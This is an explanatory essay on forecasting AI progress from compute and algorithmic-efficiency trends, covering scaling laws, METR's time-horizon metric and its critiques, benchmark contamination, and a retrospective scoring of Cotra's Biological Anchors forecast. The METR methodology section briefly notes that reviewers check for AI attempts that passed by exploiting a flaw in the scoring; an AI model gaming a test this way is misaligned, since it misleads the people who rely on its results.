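# Compute and algorithmic-efficiency growth as evidence for AI forecasts when benchmarks are disputed

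## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and what a forecast from them needs

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach a given ability, such as doing all the programming at a software company or running a research project without human help. Most quantitative forecasts start with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The forecaster plots models' scores against their release dates, fits a line, and extends it to the score that seems to match the ability in question.

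That only works if the score means what the forecaster takes it to mean. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) acknowledges that the measure is limited because all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR also thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone for three years.

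When benchmark trends are in doubt, forecasters can extrapolate trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency instead. Developers use more computing power for each generation of models, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less of it. Forecasters can measure computing power without relying on a disputed test. Trends in these inputs might therefore help them predict when future abilities will arrive, even when the trend in scores cannot. How well this works depends on what the inputs are and what else a forecaster has to add to get a date.

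### Counting the inputs

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in the final training run of a released model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Estimators can calculate it from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data, without testing what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Estimators multiply the figure for one chip by the number of chips, but they also have to guess the utilisation, because in practice chips run well below their rated speed. For the second method, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model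 and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

It is not fully settled whether a count of compute should include post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out, partly because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total. That is harder to justify now that reasoning models learn to work through problems during post-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noted in a 2026 newsletter essay on software progress that there is too little public data on this stage to work out how fast it is growing.

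*Research compute* is everything a developer uses for experiments and training, excluding the compute that serves users. It is much larger than the compute used for the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and over roughly the following year 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Measured in FLOP instead of spending, the final runs' shares could be higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The gap matters for forecasting because better methods come out of the experiments. A developer could keep its final run the same size for a year, spend heavily on research and still release a better model.

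*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much less training compute a newer method needs for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as the "compute-equivalent gain" f(C), where an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f(C). If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is 3. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data also reduces the compute needed, and Epoch AI's essay suggests that data may account for most of the improvement.

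Multiplying the two quantities gives *effective compute*:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date or method, and E is effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the reference method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an early estimate of the growth in E. Compute in the largest AI experiments rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency gains of about 25× brought the increase in effective compute to 7.5 million-fold.

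Suppose training compute grows 5× a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* for frontier language models since 2020, and efficiency grows 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. Forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), which they can add, so 0.70 plus 0.48 makes about 1.18 OOMs a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes a little over two and a half years. The 3× is much less certain than the 5×. Epoch AI's essay gives a range of 2× to 50× a year for efficiency growth. If compute still grew 5× a year, the thousandfold increase would take three years at the low end of that range and fifteen months at the high end.

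The formula also treats A as a single number, whereas f(C) allows the efficiency gain to vary with compute. A new method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5 in a small training run and by a factor of 50 in a large one. Some of the growth in A would then result from growth in C, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow growth in A.

### Loss and usefulness

The reason to expect anything at all from a count of operations is a regularity in *validation loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text that was absent from its training data. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of widely varying sizes and found that, if the developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data, loss falls as a power law:

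L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but the exponent is small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. If effective compute grows 15× a year, that would take roughly five years. Later versions of the law add a floor below which loss cannot fall, so halving it may take longer.

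How far to extend such a curve is a separate question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, with slopes that differ between training regimes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the scaling law is present even in models with only 4 million parameters, but that researchers can easily miss it. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated the loss to larger models.

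A model with a lower loss is also not necessarily more useful. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it stayed flat, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or got worse. Which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering test also depended on whether they measured loss on web text or program code.

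Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the more hopeful finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between two designs in a laboratory. But the condition doesn't hold for a forecast, which covers years in which developers keep changing the data, and better data is part of what A includes.

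### From inputs to a date

Suppose the growth rate were certain and the scaling law exact. There would still be no date. An input-based forecast needs a growth rate for the inputs, a rule that converts effective compute into capability, and a threshold that counts as arrival. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how they fit together. Its central equation, with the symbols changed to match the ones above, is:

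f = σ(v × (log E − log H))

The output f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, H is the effective compute at which the share reaches one half, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The growth rate of the inputs drives E. The curve, with its v and H, is the conversion rule, and the threshold is the value of f that the forecaster chooses to count as arrival (Kwa mostly uses 99%).

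Records of chips and training runs are evidence only about effective compute (E). Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. If E grows 15× a year, that step takes from just under seven months to about a year and a half. Better data on compute would not narrow the range for v, which would require observations of how much of researchers' work AI does. Kwa describes his present values as "basically educated guesses".

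Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, run into the same gap from another direction. They write METR's time horizon as F(A × C), an unknown function of effective compute. Differentiating it gives

growth of horizon = elasticity × (growth of C + growth of A)

where the growth rates are logarithmic and the elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% more effective compute. With an elasticity of 1, a year of 15× growth makes the horizon 15 times longer. With an elasticity of 0.5, it makes the horizon a little under 4 times longer. The inputs are identical in the two cases. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the elasticity has been constant, because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That is a reasonable inference, but half of it rests on the benchmark that the forecaster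 was hoping to do without.

Older forecasts based the compute threshold for advanced AI on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, or of how much it would take to train a brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead sets the threshold, in effective compute, by extrapolating the time horizon, on the grounds that benchmark trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. That may well be true, but any fault in the time horizon then carries over into the threshold, however well compute is measured.

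So of the three parts, only the growth rate comes from data on inputs, and it does so only in part. Anyone with the right records can count C, but estimating A requires a definition of "the same result", and therefore a measure of performance. Heim and Koessler argue that effective compute in general tracks what matters only as well as the metric behind it does. Validation loss is a smooth measure that uses no task benchmark, but its link to usefulness is uncertain, while benchmark scores are more closely related to usefulness and reflect any flaws in the benchmark.

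### What "independent" could mean

People who call input trends independent evidence may mean only that the trends were measured without benchmarks. Training compute is independent in this sense. Algorithmic efficiency is too if it is measured by loss, but most of the estimates for language models that Epoch AI's essay collects need a measure of capability, typically benchmark scores.

A stronger claim is that input trends and benchmark trends go wrong for different reasons, which would make input trends a useful check on benchmarks. Compute estimates can be wrong because developers keep their chip counts secret or an estimator misjudges utilisation, while benchmark scores can mislead because developers tune their models to the test or the test is unlike real work. If these errors are unrelated, agreement between the two trends should raise confidence in both. Efficiency estimates based on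 benchmark scores do not offer this check, because tuning models to the tests makes both trends look faster than they are. Estimates based on validation loss may not offer it either. If models were improving mainly at whatever is easy to measure, validation loss and benchmark scores could both fail to show this.

The most demanding claim is that inputs are sufficient, so that a forecaster could derive a date from them without any benchmark. A model that Epoch AI published in 2023 comes fairly close to doing this. It projects spending and hardware performance to get the physical FLOP available each year, multiplies by algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with a requirement derived from the scaling law for loss. As loss falls, a human judge needs to read more of an AI's text to tell it apart from an expert's. Epoch AI counts AI as transformative once the judge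 needs about as much text as a scientific manuscript contains.

The compute requirement is estimated without a task benchmark, but the estimate needs two inputs that the scaling law does not supply, which are the length of text and how much slower a human judge is than an ideal statistical one. Epoch AI took both from an internal poll. The 80% interval for the length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median for the judge's slowness was a factor of 53, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290. Epoch AI called this perhaps the most subjective parameter of all. The rate of algorithmic progress came from computer vision, adjusted by another polled guess about how well it would carry over. Such a forecast avoids the faults of the time horizon, but it replaces the benchmark with the forecasters' own judgement.

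## A disputed benchmark: METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores have no obvious meaning outside the test. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60%, the model has improved, but it is hard to say what it can now do that it couldn't before. To address this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. Forecasters quickly adopted it. Critics have since attacked nearly every step of the calculation, and METR's own staff have published some of the figures most awkward for the metric.

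### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. The original paper used about 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, has 228, ranging from questions that take a person one second to projects that take more than 20 hours.

METR then pays professional contractors to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful runs, so runs of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours, where an ordinary average would give 5. If nobody finished a task, or METR never asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates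 its length.

Next, the AI model attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Kwa's model. METR fits h and β to the passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

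METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With those values, the curve gives a model an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each task near the horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

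### The trend and its acceleration

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the original paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. For 2023 to 2025 alone, with its shortest tasks excluded, the paper found a rate within 11% of the long-run one.

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, close to the original figure, but only 130.8 days for models released since 2023. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at the second, about 6.9-fold.

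The choice between the two rates shifts the forecast by about eight months. METR originally extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and projected that models would reach it in 2030. From 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to double another 3.8 times to get there. That would take about two years at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one, so models would reach the month-long horizon in early 2028 or mid-2027.

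### Disputes about the level

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if its suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. The original suite had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range where many of the best models of 2025 fell, so solving one or two more or fewer of them could change a model's estimate a lot. METR conceded that it lacked tasks longer than two hours, and Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

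METR's estimates for individual models have wide confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end is an extrapolation beyond the data. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

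The statistical method also matters more for models near the top of the suite. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a regularisation penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve flatter than the data warranted. Most of the data for a strong model come from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR called this a mistake and removed the penalty, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

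A METR review later that month found other modelling choices that matter as much or more. In one test, the reviewer changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallow, and without them the curve dropped more steeply. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

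The same review left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. That seems likelier than training on the public tasks, since Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

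METR bases its human completion times only on successful runs. If a contractor gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves it out of the calculation. METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with the failures included and found horizons 28–47% longer. So this flaw makes AI look less capable than it is, whereas most of METR's critics are concerned about the opposite error.

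Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample was very small and drawn from METR's own peers. METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. It also says that its times are probably longer than professionals would take in their usual jobs, because the contractors start each task without any background. The times are also very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed runs fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

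METR's general reply is that most of these alternatives leave the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of error than the statistics. This is true, but the intervals are so wide that staying inside them isn't very reassuring about any one model's estimate.

Errors in the level, though, affect a forecast less than they seem to. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours, and horizons doubled every 130.8 days, every subsequent milestone would come about three months later. A 20% cut would delay them by six weeks. The difference is large only across the full interval from 5 to 66 hours, whose ends give dates about 16 months apart. Compute records can't show which of these numbers is right. At most, they can help a forecaster judge a sudden jump. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had come out two months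 earlier, and a jump of that size would be more believable if training compute or efficiency had jumped as well.

### Disputes about the slope

METR has always put more weight on the growth rate than on any model's score. The tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error that doubles or halves some of the times barely changes the slope of a trend line across the whole range. It also makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. ErnestScribbler confirmed this for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

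But an error that grows with task length could still distort the recent trend. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human runs. If METR's researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take, they could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the estimated trend too slow. Only METR's unpublished data could test this.

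A more basic objection is that equal proportional increases in human time may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and that the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

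If Fithian is right about difficulty, progress since the end of 2024 seems to have been even faster, relative to the earlier period, than the doubling times suggest. By Lee's figures, frontier models went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, crossing most of the easy stretch in 21 months. They then went from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase over a harder stretch, in 14 months.

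*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the straight line on METR's chart is almost a product of the method. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will nearly always continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to add only models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve on exactly this kind of task. In response to questions about the trend's shape, METR says it compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better.

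The post has a point about the shape, since the number of extra hours credited for a newly solved task depends on the method. It is less convincing about the speed, because a logistic curve doesn't determine whether the model that solves the next task arrives in two months or in two years. The remark about developers is more troubling, because they can use any task that a program can grade for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success. METR admits that it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance even slightly. If developers have trained more heavily on gradable tasks since 2024, part of the faster slope is specific to those tasks and would not carry over to other work.

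Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not show how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, puts recent growth at about 10× a year, up from roughly 3× before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer increase it so quickly. Others expect growth to speed up, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. METR notes that in the AI Futures model, changing the assumption about how sharply growth speeds up can move the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists to inform that assumption.

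Data on inputs could help most here. The argument for a slower pace depends on compute, so nobody can test it from time horizons alone. If compute, and efficiency measured without task benchmarks, also started growing faster around 2024, the acceleration is more likely to be real, and its future depends on whether developers can sustain that growth. If neither sped up, a change in the kind of training or a fault in the benchmark becomes a better explanation.

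### Disputes about what the horizon means for real work

The remaining criticisms would apply even if METR had measured every horizon exactly. Witkin mainly complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR itself reported in its original paper that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

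The 50% success threshold is also disputed. After the Mythos Preview result, Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies that the 80% trend is very similar and that it expects the same at higher levels, but it cannot check those levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus's objection therefore still applies to any job where one failure in ten is too many.

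Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used data from other benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields. Horizons in mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were between 50 minutes and over 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year. The time a task takes a human also may not always track its difficulty for an AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success, although price should be a fair proxy for hours of work, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

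AI companies have recently begun to publish figures from their own work, which allow a more direct comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Those horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, into an 80% time horizon, not from METR's own measurements. Naam notes that forecasters expected a gap of up to tenfold, because a specialist is much quicker than the generally skilled programmers whom METR times. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

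Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At a 23% success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

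Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably hand over harder work as the agents improve. The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

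Epoch AI ran a smaller test of the same kind, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The organization gave six models tasks from its actual work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR has moved in this direction too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR's staff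 gave poor ratings to the new AI evaluations that models designed, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks should ease the problem that led to the 16-hour warning, but they may make Cunningham's worry worse if METR has to estimate most of their lengths.

Data on inputs help very little here. If benchmark horizons were always 33 times too long, a forecaster could correct for that by adding five doublings, or about 22 months at the faster rate. If the gap is widening, no fixed correction will work. Either way, forecasters have to measure the gap by observing AI at work.

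### Two other benchmarks with similar problems

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs and requests from open-source software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model's change is correct. It was long a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The bad tests distort the level of scores by lowering them and capping them below 100%. The leaked problems raise scores, and if later models have seen more of them, they also distort the slope. A forecaster who sees the score flatten can't tell whether progress has slowed or models have reached the ceiling.

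The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, is about the test conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes both results. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one is closer to what a developer could get out of this model in practice. The difference of almost 30 points comes from the software around the model, so an estimate of its training compute would be the same for both scores.

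## The 2020 Biological Anchors forecast and its later scoring

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made the most complete early forecast of advanced AI based on inputs such as compute and algorithmic progress. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors), gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Most AI forecasters now expect it between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and much of the difference comes from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve slowly.

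### Anchors, spending and prices

By transformative AI, Cotra meant AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so that the question becomes when a developer could afford enough of it. That happens in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ R / A

Here R is the compute needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020.

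Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra estimated it from biology. She supposed that a model that does about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative once trained. The training compute then depends on how much practice the model needs. Three of her six anchors assume different "horizons" for the model, meaning how long it has to work before it learns whether it did well. METR's time horizon is a different measure. The other three anchors start from a human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

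| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median R (FLOP) | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain as a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | Model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
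| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors and 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were too low. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, she described a distribution for R that spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

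On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. A dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the largest run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Until spending reached the cap, training compute would then grow 1.87× a year, combining 1.41× from higher spending and 1.32× from falling prices.

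By 2025, better algorithms would have reduced the medium-horizon anchor's requirement to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, still 13 million times more than the largest training run. With algorithmic efficiency growing 1.41× a year, effective compute would grow about 2.6× a year and close the gap in 17 years, in 2042. Cotra's overall median was later, partly because she capped all three trends and gave some weight to anchors that required much more compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, describes these as probabilities that the necessary compute would be *attainable*. Whether anyone would use it to build transformative AI is a separate question.

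### An efficiency rate from image recognition

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading open-source image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7× a year.

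For comparison, Cotra also cited commercial software whose running time on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She also cited an older study of six areas of computing, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then decided that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than this implied. Researchers could aim directly at a clear target like image-recognition accuracy, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure how much compute that took. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or efficiency growth of only 1.2× to 1.4× a year. Compounded over 20 years, growth of 1.7× a year multiplies efficiency by about 40,000, compared with 190 for growth of 1.3×.

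Her argument was reasonable, but it led in the wrong direction. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, later estimated a halving time of 8 months for language models, close to 3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is inside that interval. Cotra's halving times are all above it, though her 2 years is above it by only 2 months.

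### The scores

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Like the 2020 model, it compares a falling compute requirement with growing training runs, but it adds a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up further progress. It predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040.

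In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. They were close on spending and hardware prices. Their large error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.3× a year, when it grew about 3×. On a log scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and measured growth in effective compute.

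*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives a wider gap, between about 2.5× a year in Davidson's original settings and about 12× in Epoch AI's data. The choice between these figures matters because GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the threshold about 12 orders of magnitude higher.

| Growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years to cross 12 OOMs | Date, starting in 2020 |
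|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | Davidson's original settings, from Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× a year | Expected growth, from Alexander | 21.6 | 2041–42 |
| 10.7× a year | Measured growth, from Alexander | 11.7 | 2031–32 |
| 12× a year | Measured growth, from Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |
| 15× a year | 5× for compute and 3× for efficiency | 10.2 | 2030 |

The 2.5× rate reproduces Cotra's median but the 3.6× rate doesn't, probably because her growth rate was never constant. Training compute would have to grow about 5× a year to get from GPT-3 to a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and only afterwards would growth drop to 1.87× a year. Her compute forecast was very good for the first five years. Alexander remarks in the comments on his essay that she got the size of the top model of 2025 almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gave a lower figure in 2022, about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which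 would not have met the median requirement of any of the six anchors.

Alexander also gives 3.6× as the *measured* growth in physical compute, well below the 5× a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 5× describes the total compute in training runs, while the 3.6× is the product of separate estimates for the factors that make runs bigger. Crox had noticed that these estimates don't multiply to the measured total. Epoch AI estimated that spending grew 2.6× a year and hardware improved 35% a year, which together make only 3.5×, but its figure for compute growth at the time was 4.6×. Crox adds that the 35% depends heavily on which years one measures.

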